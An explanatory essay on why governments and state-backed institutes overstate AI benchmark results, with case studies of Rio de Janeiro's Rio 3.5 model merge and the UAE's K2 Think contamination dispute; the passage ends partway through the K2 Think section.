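# Incentives for governments to overstate the benchmark results of state-backed AI

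## How a benchmark claim is made, and what a sponsor gains from a high one

A state-backed model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a national or city government, or a body under its control, has built, funded or formally selected. Most are large language models, which learn patterns from very large collections of text and then write text or computer code and answer questions. Governments that launch one often announce its benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models by running them on the same tasks and ranking them by score.

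The sponsor of a state-backed model is the government or public body that pays for it and gains from its reputation. Often the sponsor, or an institute that depends on it, also chooses the tests, runs them and publishes the results. This leaves room for overstatement, meaning a reported result better than a fair, independent test of the same system would give. Overstatement includes honest error as well as deceit, since intent is usually much harder to establish. Recent disputes over state-backed models concern Rio de Janeiro's Rio 3.5 model, the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think model and South Korea's national model competition. The same problem arises when governments publish their own growth figures, school test results and pollution readings, which outsiders have been checking for decades.

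### From thirty questions to a score

One common test of a model's mathematical ability uses the AIME, an American competition exam for school students with 30 questions each year. An evaluator sends each question to the model, a program extracts the final answer from the response, and the score is the percentage of answers that match the official ones. The evaluator makes many decisions in this process, and several of them affect the score.

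Language models choose each fragment of text partly at random. A number called the random seed determines the random draws, and a setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely fragment. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models twenty times each, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the shortest tests varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on a different cluster of computers changed its score on AIME, a 30-question mathematics test, by up to 8 points. Tight limits on answer length lowered scores because models were cut off before reaching a result. The models date from early 2025, but a 30-question test is just as short for a stronger system, so its score will also be noisy unless it is close to 0% or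 100%.

Choosing good settings for a model is legitimate. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model, since each has its own best value. But the comparison is unfair if a developer tunes its own model carefully and runs competitors on default settings.

A score on its own usually has no inherent meaning, as Miller (2024) observes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Readers need a baseline, which is the rival or earlier model against which a developer compares its result. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes three ways baselines go wrong: developers choose which rivals to include, they usually re-score those rivals themselves alongside their own model, and they choose which benchmarks to report. A sponsor can therefore produce a lead without changing its own model's score, by leaving out the strongest rival or testing it with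 a limit that cuts its answers short.

A score is also invalid if the model was trained on the test questions, because it may be recalling answers that it could not have worked out. This is called contamination. It can happen by accident, since developers train on text from the web, which includes old exam papers. It can also be deliberate. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) compared the best systems on a public leaderboard with versions of T5, an older Google model, that had been deliberately overfitted to test material. The overfitted models scored well on tasks such as legal questions and school mathematics, despite having no general ability.

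The remedy is a held-out test, whose questions developers cannot see until the model has been scored. A newly written exam comes close to that, and a model's advantage can disappear on it. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-ran a mathematics model called LIMR, it beat the model it was built from by ten points on the 2024 AIME (30.7% against 20.7%). On the 2025 exam, it scored 7.8% and the original model 8.7%. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would repeated tuning against the 2024 questions, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which happened.

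### The best of ten runs

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% and it takes a 30-question test. Miller gives the standard error of its score, roughly the typical distance between one run's result and the true figure, as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. Here that is √(0.16/30), or about 7.3 percentage points, so a single run might easily give 73% or 87%.

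A developer can inflate a score by running a 30-question test ten times and publishing only the highest result. If the model has an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, it averages 24 correct answers per run, but the best of ten runs averages about 27. The published score is then about 90%, some ten points too high, even though every figure behind it is genuine. This is selective reporting, which means publishing results only for the tests, runs, settings or rival models that make one's own model look better.

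A gain of ten points is near the top of the range for this example. Real questions differ in difficulty, and if a model always solves the easy ones and always fails the hard ones, its scores will vary less between runs than the formula implies. One small model that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested on the AIME averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation between runs of 4.8 points. Taking the best of ten runs with about that spread would still add seven or eight points. The developer could honestly report the average of the ten runs without doing any more. In the 80% example, the standard error of that average is about 2.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues treat ten runs as the minimum for tests this small.

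Noise of this size also makes most claims to have beaten a rival unreliable. If two models each score around 80% on 30 questions, the standard error of the gap between them is about 10 points by Miller's simpler formula, so the gap would need to be about 20 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. Comparing the two models question by question reduces the gap needed, but few press releases report one large enough to meet even that lower threshold.

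An engineer may try several prompts and settings, keep the one that works best and report its score on the same questions used to choose it, without thinking of this as selection. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that this "winner's curse" can make near ties, and even slight declines, look like gains, and can change which system an organisation would choose to deploy.

The best-documented case involves private companies. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by having visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in the month before it released its Llama 4 models.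 To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site that they were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them, so a company free to publish only the higher score would have gained four places.

Chatbot Arena called the criticism misleading, replying in the news story *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. That answers part of the criticism. Picking the best of 27 versions is ordinary product development if the versions really differ. But luck still affects the winner's public score if that score includes the votes used to pick it, rather than only fresh votes collected afterwards. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, so they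 had an interest in the outcome, but the duplicate-model experiment is simple and its logic does not depend on who ran it.

### Why governments pay for models

Singapore funds the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, Switzerland has Apertus, and the United Arab Emirates backs the Falcon models through a state research institute (Lu, Xu and colleagues, *Buy versus Build an LLM*, 2026). A Dutch government agency began funding a national model, GPT-NL, in 2023. *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026) lists it alongside the European Union's OpenEuroLLM project and a British Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million. *Sovereign AI* (2025) records that India has set aside about $1.14 billion for its IndiaAI Mission, which combines computing infrastructure with support for domestic models, and that Saudi Arabia has launched a state-backed company, HUMAIN, to build Arabic models.

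*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) groups the official reasons for state-backed AI under four headings: the security and continuity of critical systems, economic value and less dependence on foreign firms, models that fit local language and law, and a stronger voice in international rule-making. The worry about foreign suppliers has a concrete basis. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) points out that the United States government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 model and delayed others, which would affect any country that had built its services on those models.

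Officials also have interests that do not appear in strategy documents. A mayor can use a successful model in an election campaign. A ministry has to defend next year's budget, and a research institute has to get its grant renewed. A country that wants to attract investors and engineers needs evidence that it can do serious work. A benchmark score suits all of them because it is a single number that is easy to compare. A government cannot easily show the public that the country has become more secure, but it can publish a score higher than that of a famous American or Chinese model.

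A sponsor can also use a high score to answer a serious objection. Tanner and colleagues warn that domestic systems may perform worse than international alternatives and that the public money invested in them may end up stranded. A sponsor facing this criticism especially needs a good result, and needs it most when the criticism is most likely to be right.

### When overstating pays

A simple rule puts these interests together. Let D be the number of points by which a sponsor overstates a score, b the gain per point, p the chance of exposure before the sponsor has secured the gain, and L the loss if exposed. Overstating pays if

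(1 − p) × b × D > p × L.

The left side is the expected gain, which the sponsor collects only if nobody catches the error in time. The right side is the expected loss. Suppose each extra point brings $1 million in budget and investment, and the result is overstated by ten points, as in the best-of-ten example. Suppose also that exposure would cost the equivalent of $50 million in cancelled funding and embarrassment, and that the chance of timely exposure is one in ten. The expected gain is then $9 million and the expected loss $5 million. The figures are invented, but changing one of them shows how it affects the comparison.

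| Situation | p | D | L ($m) | Expected gain ($m) | Expected loss ($m) | Overstating pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside check | 10% | 10 | 50 | 9.0 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Outsiders test before the announcement | 30% | 10 | 50 | 7.0 | 15.0 | No |
| Sponsor must publish the average of all runs | 10% | 2 | 50 | 1.8 | 5.0 | No |
| Exposure costs twice as much | 10% | 10 | 100 | 9.0 | 10.0 | No, narrowly |
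| Outsiders test a year later | 2% | 10 | 50 | 9.8 | 1.0 | Yes |

With these values the break-even chance of exposure is one in six. An independent evaluator is one that the sponsor cannot influence through appointment, payment, choice of tests or control of publication. Such an evaluator mainly affects p, the chance of exposure, and D, the room for overstatement. It raises p by testing the model itself, and it reduces D by fixing the questions, the settings and the number of runs in advance. A careful replication that appears after the budget vote or the election hardly changes p, because the sponsor already has what it wanted. The evaluator can raise L, the penalty for exposure, somewhat by publishing its findings under its own name, but voters, auditors and funders impose most of that penalty. It has little influence over b, the reward for a higher score, because whoever hands out the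 rewards sets it. In South Korea's national model competition, for instance, benchmark results made up 40% of the marks that decided which teams kept their state support.

The rule treats p as fixed, but in practice a large exaggeration is easier to catch than a small one. Suppose a sponsor claims 90% on a 30-question test for a model whose true rate is 80%. If an outsider runs the test once, the claim is less than one and a half standard errors above the expected score, so a lower result is weak evidence of exaggeration. After ten runs, the gap is more than four standard errors and is hard to attribute to chance. Modest overstatement on short tests should therefore be the safest kind for sponsors, and a critic with a small budget will struggle to expose it.

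An institute will overstate its results even if nobody calculates the gain, as long as its staff choose the more favorable test setting whenever they have a choice and hear no complaint.

### Goodhart and Campbell

Economists and psychologists described the general problem half a century ago. The British economist Charles Goodhart raised it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, when central banks were trying to control inflation by steering the quantity of money. Each bank had targeted the measure of money with the most stable past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had targeted. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes, which became known as Goodhart's law. In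 a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Many people know it through the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Goodhart also writes that authorities often have an incentive to show that they have met a target they set, and that they may not intervene when they see the people they supervise manipulating the result, so that they can claim success. A ministry that funds a laboratory and wants a good score has the same reason not to ask how the laboratory got it.

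The American psychologist Donald Campbell drew a harsher conclusion from the study of social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more a quantitative indicator is used for a society's decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. He conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one anecdote closely resembles benchmark contamination. A school programme in Texarkana paid private contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and an outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught the answers to specific questions from it. Campbell also reports rumours that some programmes ran the test before teaching began in a way that kept scores low, so that the later gain would look larger, much as a weak baseline exaggerates an AI model's improvement.

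Campbell compared voting and census figures in Chicago. People there distrusted election results despite elaborate safeguards, but trusted the census, which had few. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently the census had decided very little. On this view, a benchmark is most reliable while nobody's funding depends on it.

Developers can game an AI benchmark by raising a model's score without improving the ability the benchmark should measure. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena conversations in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of the same style rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks.

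### What changes when the developer answers to a government

Companies also overstate benchmark results, and their rewards for a high score can be enormous. The most obvious difference between a company and a government sponsor is that a company's customers can switch to another supplier if its model falls short of the advertised score. The users of a state-backed model may be civil servants or schools that work with whatever the government provides, and the taxpayers who financed it cannot withdraw their money, so L in the rule is smaller for a government sponsor.

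The people best placed to check the claim may also depend on the sponsor. Lu and colleagues use "government" to mean ministries, state-backed research bodies and private firms over which the state has enough leverage. A university group or national testing institute outside this definition may still apply to the sponsoring ministry for grants. National pride adds to the reluctance to criticise, since criticising the national model, unlike a company's, can look disloyal. Governments have also usually promised success before they have a model to test. Campbell (1969) wrote in *Reforms as Experiments* that a political system which commits itself in advance to its reforms "cannot tolerate learning of failure". He recommended that advocates justify a programme by the seriousness of the problem and leave open whether the programme will work. Critics replied that people work half-heartedly for a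 leader who sounds tentative, and Campbell accepted that this was a real difficulty.

Sponsors also have reasons not to overstate results. If a city runs its own services on a model with a false score, residents will get wrong answers and staff will spend time correcting them. A country that wants a model for its security has even more to lose from believing an inflated score. When sponsors publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with suitable computers can repeat the test, which can raise the chance of catching an overstatement faster than any official inspection. Opposition politicians and journalists have their own reasons to check the claims. A government whose stated aim is a good model in Dutch or Malay doesn't need to win a mathematics contest, and can admit to a middling score there without embarrassment.

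How much the duty to use the model restrains a sponsor from overstating its score depends on who bears the consequences. The office that announces the score is seldom the one that answers the public's questions, and it benefits on launch day, months before anyone knows how the service performs. The benchmark may also test skills the service doesn't need. A model whose real mathematics score is ten points below the published one can still adequately help residents find the right form, so daily use would never reveal the error.

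## Rio de Janeiro's Rio 3.5 model

On 2 April 2026, Rio de Janeiro City Hall (2026) announced that IplanRio, the municipal technology company, had produced Rio 3 Open, a family of six AI models that anyone could download, modify and use commercially for free. João Carabetta, IplanRio's president, said he wanted the city to develop its own AI "without depending on foreign platforms". City Hall added that the models could run on local computers, so sensitive data would not have to leave Brazil.

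At that point, IplanRio did not claim to have built the models from scratch. Carabetta told the news site Mobile Time that his staff had modified Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), an account of the subsequent dispute by the programming blog AkitaOnRails. Many developers adapt open models because it costs far less than training one from scratch. The city expected to use its models to scan security-camera footage, analyse accountability documents and answer residents' questions.

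On 13 June IplanRio released its next model, Rio 3.5 Open 397B, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The model has 397 billion weights. IplanRio called it "frontier-class" and said it had started from Qwen 3.5 397B and improved on it through post-training, which is further training of an existing model. It also published a table of scores with large gains over Qwen. News of the release spread online over the weekend. The mayor, Eduardo Cavaliere, wrote on social media that the city had spent a year training the model in Rio and paid for it with public money.

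On 14 June, Nex-AGI, a laboratory connected to the Shanghai Innovation Institute, accused the city of misdescribing the model. Nex-AGI had released its own model, Nex-N2-Pro, about a week before. A user named 00INDEX, writing for the laboratory on the code-sharing site GitHub, said that Rio's weights were a direct blend of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen and showed no sign of training by IplanRio.

IplanRio rewrote its Hugging Face page about an hour later, according to AkitaOnRails. The new text acknowledged a merge of the two models, blamed an "incorrect upload" and apologised "profusely". IplanRio also removed the score table and deleted the weight files. Twelve hours after the deletion, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News found that it had not replaced the files.

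### Testing whether a model is a blend of two others

A model stores its weights in large blocks called tensors. If two models have the same structure, an engineer can merge them by averaging each weight in one with the weight at the same position in the other. For a blend of Nex-N2-Pro (Nex for short) and Qwen, the recipe is

Rio = a × Nex + (1 − a) × Qwen,

where a is Nex's share. The engineer needs storage space and a short program, but no training. The method works best when both models have the same parent. Nex-AGI had made Nex-N2-Pro by training Qwen 3.5 397B further, so the two differed only by the changes that this training had made, and a blend keeps a fraction of each change. Averaging two models with unrelated origins would normally produce a useless one.

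Subtracting Qwen from both sides of the recipe gives a test:

Rio − Qwen = a × (Nex − Qwen).

If Rio is a blend, each of its weights lies the same fraction, a, of the way from Qwen to Nex. Suppose a is 0.57. A weight that is 0.200 in Qwen and 0.300 in Nex would then be 0.257 in the blend, and one that is −0.500 in Qwen and −0.540 in Nex would be −0.5228. If a laboratory had instead trained Qwen on its own data, the weights would have changed by different amounts and in different directions, so no single fraction would fit them all.

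Nex-AGI calculated a and the fit for each tensor. The fit measures how closely the direction of Rio's changes from Qwen matches the direction of Nex's changes. A fit of 1 means that the directions are identical, and unrelated models score close to 0. The Context's *Rio's sovereign LLM falls apart* (2026) puts the fit expected by chance in tensors this large at about 0.0001 either side of zero.

The routed-expert tensors contain about 387 billion of the model's 397 billion weights. For these tensors, Nex-AGI reported that *a* was 0.571, with a spread of only 0.0016, and that the fit was 0.993. For the other components, it reported values of *a* between 0.574 and 0.586 and a fit between 0.984 and 0.991. The pattern held in all 60 layers.

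The steadiness of a matters as much as the high fit. If IplanRio had trained Nex-N2-Pro a little more, the fit would also have been high, but a would have been close to 1. If two laboratories had separately trained Qwen on similar material, their changes might overlap more than chance predicts, so The Context's figure is a generous comparison. Even so, that overlap could not plausibly produce both a fit of 0.99 and nearly the same a throughout the network.

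The fit is 0.993, slightly short of 1, so about 1.4% of the squared size of Rio's changes lies outside the direction of Nex's. Rounding could account for this, because developers usually store weights at low precision and post-training changes them only slightly. A very light round of further training could leave a similar remainder. The figures are therefore strong evidence against substantial training by IplanRio on the published file, but weaker evidence against any training at all.

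The city's service ran the model with a hidden instruction that it was Rio. In a second, simpler test, Nex-AGI removed the instruction and asked the model 120 times who it was. The model called itself Nex in 95 answers and Rio in none. Some answers repeated a description of Nex-AGI's own organisation. As AkitaOnRails points out, this is weaker evidence than the weights, since a model can pick up another model's name from its training data.

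Nex-AGI had an interest in the outcome, because the accusation also advertised its new model. Outsiders repeated its figures without checking them. AkitaOnRails' author found the analysis convincing but did not rerun it. *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, the developer tarruda's repackaging of the model for smaller computers, repeated the finding with a note that it was unverified. Anyone who kept the files could easily replicate the analysis. Hugging Face counted more than 190,000 downloads of the model in the month to 20 June, although automated systems may account for many of those.

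The lack of replication matters less here than in most disputes because IplanRio admitted the merge, against its own interest. That admission is good evidence that Nex-N2-Pro went into the model, but the claims about the exact proportions and the absence of later training still depend on Nex-AGI's figures.

### The baseline missing from the score table

IplanRio removed its score table, but a copy of the original page survives on Hugging Face, and FriendliAI, a company that hosts models, has a second copy with the same columns. The table covered 22 benchmarks and compared Rio with the Qwen model it came from and four rivals: Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5. It did not include Nex-N2-Pro.

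The main result was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming benchmark that tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Rio scored 70.8 and Qwen, its base model, scored 52.5, a gain of 18.3 points. IplanRio repeated this figure in a separate list of gains over Qwen, which covered 11 of the 22 benchmarks. On the 11 omitted benchmarks, Rio gained less than two points on seven, tied on one and scored lower on three. A careful reader could find these results in the full table higher up the page, so the selection did little harm.

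Rio's lead over rivals was small even in IplanRio's own figures. Excluding GPT 5.5, Rio had the best score outright on six of the 22 benchmarks, each time by less than one point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, it led the next model by 0.4 points, which is less than one question. IplanRio did not state how many times it ran each test or how much the scores varied, so nobody could tell whether these leads were due to chance.

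Adding the missing baseline, Nex-N2-Pro, changes the comparison more. Nex-AGI lists its own scores for the model on Hugging Face, and eight of those benchmarks also appear in IplanRio's table.

| Benchmark | Qwen 3.5 397B (credited) | Rio 3.5 | Nex-N2-Pro (not credited) | Rio minus Qwen | Rio minus Nex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 52.5 | 70.8 | 75.3 | +18.3 | −4.5 |
| DeepSWE | 6.0 | 23.0 | 33.6 | +17.0 | −10.6 |
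| Apex | 9.4 | 29.2 | 36.5 | +19.8 | −7.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 50.9 | 58.1 | 58.8 | +7.2 | −0.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.2 | 80.2 | 80.8 | +4.0 | −0.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 88.4 | 90.9 | 90.7 | +2.5 | +0.2 |
| IFEval | 92.6 | 93.4 | 94.0 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| GDPval (a rating, not a percentage) | 1200 | 1533 | 1585 | +333 | −52 |

Rio beat Qwen on all eight benchmarks but trailed Nex-N2-Pro on seven. With Qwen as the baseline, the city technology company had raised a leading open model's Terminal-Bench score by 18 points, but with Nex-N2-Pro as the baseline, it had made a stronger model four or five points worse.

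The size of that loss is uncertain, because the two developers may have tested under different conditions. On Terminal-Bench, GPT 5.5 scores 83.4 in Nex-AGI's table and 78.2 in IplanRio's, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 72.0 and 67.9. These differences of four or five points are about the same as the gap between Nex-N2-Pro and Rio, so the two models could be equal on that benchmark. The larger gaps on DeepSWE and Apex seem more reliable, since the rivals that appear in both tables have the same scores there, but both developers may have copied those scores from elsewhere. Only a test of all three models under the same settings would settle the question, and no one had published such a test by late June.

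AkitaOnRails had earlier run a small independent test of the two models used to make Rio 3.5, Qwen 3.5 397B and Nex-N2-Pro, asking each to build a web application with the same software library. Nex-N2-Pro scored 83 out of 100 and produced a working application. Qwen scored 42 and used library commands that do not exist. One task is weak evidence of general ability, but the result is consistent with Nex-AGI's claim that its training had greatly improved Qwen at programming before IplanRio used either model.

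Leaving out a baseline is a form of overstatement even when every number in the table is correct. IplanRio's central claim was about improvement, which is fairly measured by comparing the new model with the best model that went into it. On Terminal-Bench, this comparison turns a reported gain of 18.3 points into a loss of up to 4.5, so the city overstated its contribution by as much as 23 points. IplanRio had already downloaded Nex-N2-Pro and used it as the larger component, so the omission can't be excused because the model was only a week old or because developers can't list every competitor.

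### The city's reply

*Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026), published by the Brazilian news site TecMundo on 17 June, reports IplanRio's response. The company confirmed that it had merged the two Chinese models. It said an operational failure had led it to publish test files early instead of the final version, and it attributed the missing credit to human error. According to the company, its own technical team had been scheduled to train the merged model further using on-policy distillation. It said it chose merging for efficiency and "fiscal responsibility", because the method gave the city good results at a low computing cost. It also pointed out that both original models have open licences that permit and encourage modification.

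Merging is a legitimate technique, and a city with a small budget has good reason to prefer it. IplanRio was right that the licences allow it to build on both models. But Nex-AGI and Alibaba released their models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence and keep its attribution notices. IplanRio had released Rio 3.5 under the shorter MIT licence and credited only Qwen. AkitaOnRails considers this a possible breach, though one that the city could easily fix.

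IplanRio's claim to TecMundo that Rio 3.5 would reduce the city's reliance on foreign software is harder to accept, because laboratories in China had done nearly all the work behind the published model. Running the model on its own computers does give the city more control than subscribing to a foreign service, and no supplier can switch it off.

IplanRio's two explanations do not quite match on whether the final model existed. Distillation trains a weaker model to behave more like a stronger one, called the teacher. In the on-policy version, the weaker model writes its own answers and is corrected using the teacher's judgement of them. On Hugging Face, IplanRio wrote that it had uploaded the merged base "instead of the final distilled model", which implies that a distilled model was ready. In its statement to TecMundo, it described distillation as a step scheduled for after the merge. Several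 Hacker News commenters objected that a team with the right files could have uploaded them within hours.

City officials also disagreed about whether the project used public money. The mayor had spoken of public funding, but Rafael Coelho, a member of the team, replied on social media that it had spent no public money and had exchanged old training code for computing credits. AkitaOnRails cites a figure of 500,000 reais for the previous generation of models, and notes that this is far too little to seriously train a model of this size. Each statement may be true of a different stage of the project. The Context leaves the question to local auditors, and one Rio taxpayer in the online discussion asked for an investigation.

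On 20 June, a week after the release, IplanRio was still promising on its page to upload the correct model as soon as possible. No outside test of a distilled Rio 3.5 had appeared by then, and none of the June accounts mentions a public audit. Whether a test or an audit came later is unconfirmed.

### Intent and the accuracy of the scores

The city gave a wrong account of where its model came from, but the evidence on whether anyone meant to deceive is mixed. The Context argues that IplanRio mixed in 40% Qwen only to make the result look new, because it could have used Nex-N2-Pro unchanged if it had wanted the strongest model. This inference is weak, because engineers often blend a specialised model with its parent to recover general abilities that the specialised training has damaged. Nex-AGI had trained mainly for programming and long tasks, and a Brazilian city might well want a model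 whose Portuguese was closer to the original's. IplanRio has not given that reason, but something like it is at least as likely as an attempt at disguise.

The hidden instruction that told the model to call itself Rio is also weak evidence, though The Context presents it as a giveaway. Developers routinely tell a model its name, including models they trained themselves.

One Hacker News commenter with no connection to the team offered a more charitable account. According to the commenter, the team had posted the model only on Reddit, and the release became popular by accident over the weekend of Brazil's opening World Cup match. The mayor then took advantage of the attention without consulting the researchers. In this account, the team had written its page for a distilled model and attached the wrong file. The team's decision to publish the weights fits this account, since letting Nex-AGI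 download the model would have been reckless if the team wanted to hide the merge.

Uploading the wrong file could explain why IplanRio's page described training that Nex-AGI could not find in the weights, but not why the page omitted Nex-N2-Pro. A distilled model would have come from the same merge and needed the same credit and the same baseline. The page did thank the Qwen team and the researchers behind a reasoning technique IplanRio used. The city's only explanation for the omission is human error. That is possible, and nobody has published an internal message or a witness's account that contradicts it.

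No one has shown that any of Rio's scores is false. On seven of the eight shared benchmarks, Rio scores between Qwen and Nex-N2-Pro, and on the eighth, GPQA Diamond, it scores 0.2 points above Nex-N2-Pro. A blended model's score need not fall between those of the models it combines, but a model made mostly from Nex-N2-Pro could easily have earned these scores, so the pattern gives no reason to suspect that they were invented.

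It is unclear which model IplanRio tested to obtain its scores. If it tested the merged file, the scores described what the public could download, but the claims about further training were wrong. If it tested a distilled model, the city advertised results for a model that nobody outside could obtain, and that model still scored below Nex-N2-Pro on most of the shared benchmarks despite its extra training. It is also unclear whether IplanRio chose the best of many merges. Changing the proportions of a merge takes little computation, so a team can try many blends and publish only the highest-scoring one, which inflates the result in the same way as publishing the best of ten runs. One Hacker News commenter described this as common practice among people who merge models, but there is no evidence that IplanRio did it.

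Rerunning the benchmarks on a saved copy of the file would remove part of the doubt, but it requires expensive hardware. Nex-AGI's example setup for Nex-N2-Pro, which is the same size as Rio 3.5, uses two servers with eight high-end processors each. AkitaOnRails did not test Rio because the model was too large for a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. Comparing weights takes a lot of storage but only simple arithmetic, and it can be done one tensor at a time.

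This difference in cost limits The Context's conclusion that open weights and overstated claims are now "mutually exclusive". Publishing the weights allowed a false claim of origin to be exposed within about a day, because Nex-AGI already had both ingredients and a commercial reason to look. Similar disputes have arisen in South Korea's national model competition. In terms of the payoff rule, once the weights were public, exposure was very likely for a false claim about origin but much less likely for an inflated score, which an outsider can check only by paying to run the model.

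## The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think model

On 9 September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and G42 released K2 Think, a free AI model for problems in mathematics, science and programming. MBZUAI, which the United Arab Emirates founded in 2019, developed the model. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, supplied computing infrastructure. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *K2 Think*, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds back G42.

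MBZUAI built K2 Think from Qwen 2.5, an older Alibaba model, much as Rio's technology company started from a later Qwen. MBZUAI credited Alibaba's model in the summary of its technical paper, so the dispute that followed was about K2 Think's scores, not its origin.

MBZUAI's main claim in its launch statement (2025) was that K2 Think, which has 32 billion parameters, "outperforms flagship reasoning models that are 20X larger." It also claimed that the model led all open-source models in mathematics across four tests. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, fits the size ratio. A model with K2 Think's size and DeepSeek's ability would let a small country run first-rate AI on far fewer chips.

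Officials repeated the claim in stronger terms. President Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan endorsed the launch two days beforehand. A notice on his official website, *In recognition of Sheikh Khalifa’s contribution to advancing science and technology* (2025), describes K2 Think as "the world's most advanced open-source reasoning model". Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser, called it a significant step for the country's AI. Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president, said in The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system* (2025) that the system was "as good as, if not better than, the best of its kind", citing internal testing. The National added that the university did not claim to match the strongest systems at everything. Semafor's *UAE unveils low-cost AI model to compete with DeepSeek* (2025) attributed the claim of equal performance to the developers.

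The people in charge of the developer, the funder and the evaluation overlapped. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, sits on MBZUAI's board and on Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs MBZUAI's board, is also on the council. In the technical paper, the K2 Think team thanked G42 for its computers and "significant expertise in evaluation methodology".

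### The scores behind the claim

The technical paper *K2-Think* (2025) reports results on four mathematics tests. The 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME have 30 questions each, as does a set from HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. The fourth test, Omni-MATH-HARD, has 173 olympiad problems. The team ran each model 16 times, more than the ten runs that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, and published the average rather than only the best run.

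K2 Think's combined score was 68.0%. GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, scored 67.2%, and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 64.4%. By Miller's simpler formula, the standard error over 16 runs of 263 questions is about 0.7 points for each score and one point for the difference between two scores. K2 Think's 0.8-point lead over GPT-OSS 120B is therefore too small to distinguish from a tie, though a tie would still have been impressive for a model about a quarter of the size.

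The individual tests support the launch statement less well. Among the nine open models in the comparison, K2 Think came first only on Omni-MATH-HARD. It came second on the 2024 AIME, fourth on the 2025 AIME and third on HMMT.

The paper also misreports some of its own coding results. The team wrote that K2 Think, with 63.97 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, significantly outperformed OpenAI's smaller open model, GPT-OSS 20B, which it listed at 42.20. In the team's results table, GPT-OSS 20B scored 73.22, and 42.20 is the score of the model on the next row. The error turned a nine-point deficit into a 22-point lead, though it is probably a copying mistake, since the correct figure is in the same paper.

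### Test questions in the training data

The most serious objections came that month in *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*, a blog post by researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. The group runs MathArena, which tests models on recent mathematics competitions to reduce the risk that the models have already seen the questions. K2 Think's team had taken its HMMT questions from MathArena.

The ETH researchers found 87 of the 173 Omni-MATH-HARD problems, half of the test, in K2 Think's training data.

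They found the same fault in LiveCodeBench, the programming test, where K2 Think had seen about 22% of the questions during training. They traced this to one training dataset, whose compilers had removed programming problems published after October 2024, but K2 Think's team used test questions going back to July 2024. The overlap matters less for the main claim, because four of the eight open rivals still beat K2 Think on this test.

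Both overlaps could easily have been accidents. The team trained only on public datasets, and public collections of hard mathematics problems tend to draw on the same olympiads as the tests. MBZUAI also published its training data, which is how the critics could count the 87 problems. A team trying to hide a known overlap would have had good reason to keep the data private. But the team could have found the overlap just as easily before the launch by searching its files for the test questions.

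Rival models may also have seen the olympiad problems in training, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI and DeepSeek did not publish the training data for the models in the comparison. MBZUAI's openness exposed it to a criticism that its competitors could avoid. That is a reason not to treat K2 Think's developers as unusually careless, but it doesn't make the test valid. If several models have seen an unknown share of the questions, their ranking shows little about which of them reasons best.

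### How the contaminated test dominated the average

The team combined the four mathematics tests by dividing the total number of correct answers by the total number of questions. There are 30 + 30 + 30 + 173 = 263 questions, so Omni-MATH-HARD has about 66% of the weight in the combined score. The 87 problems from the training data have about a third.

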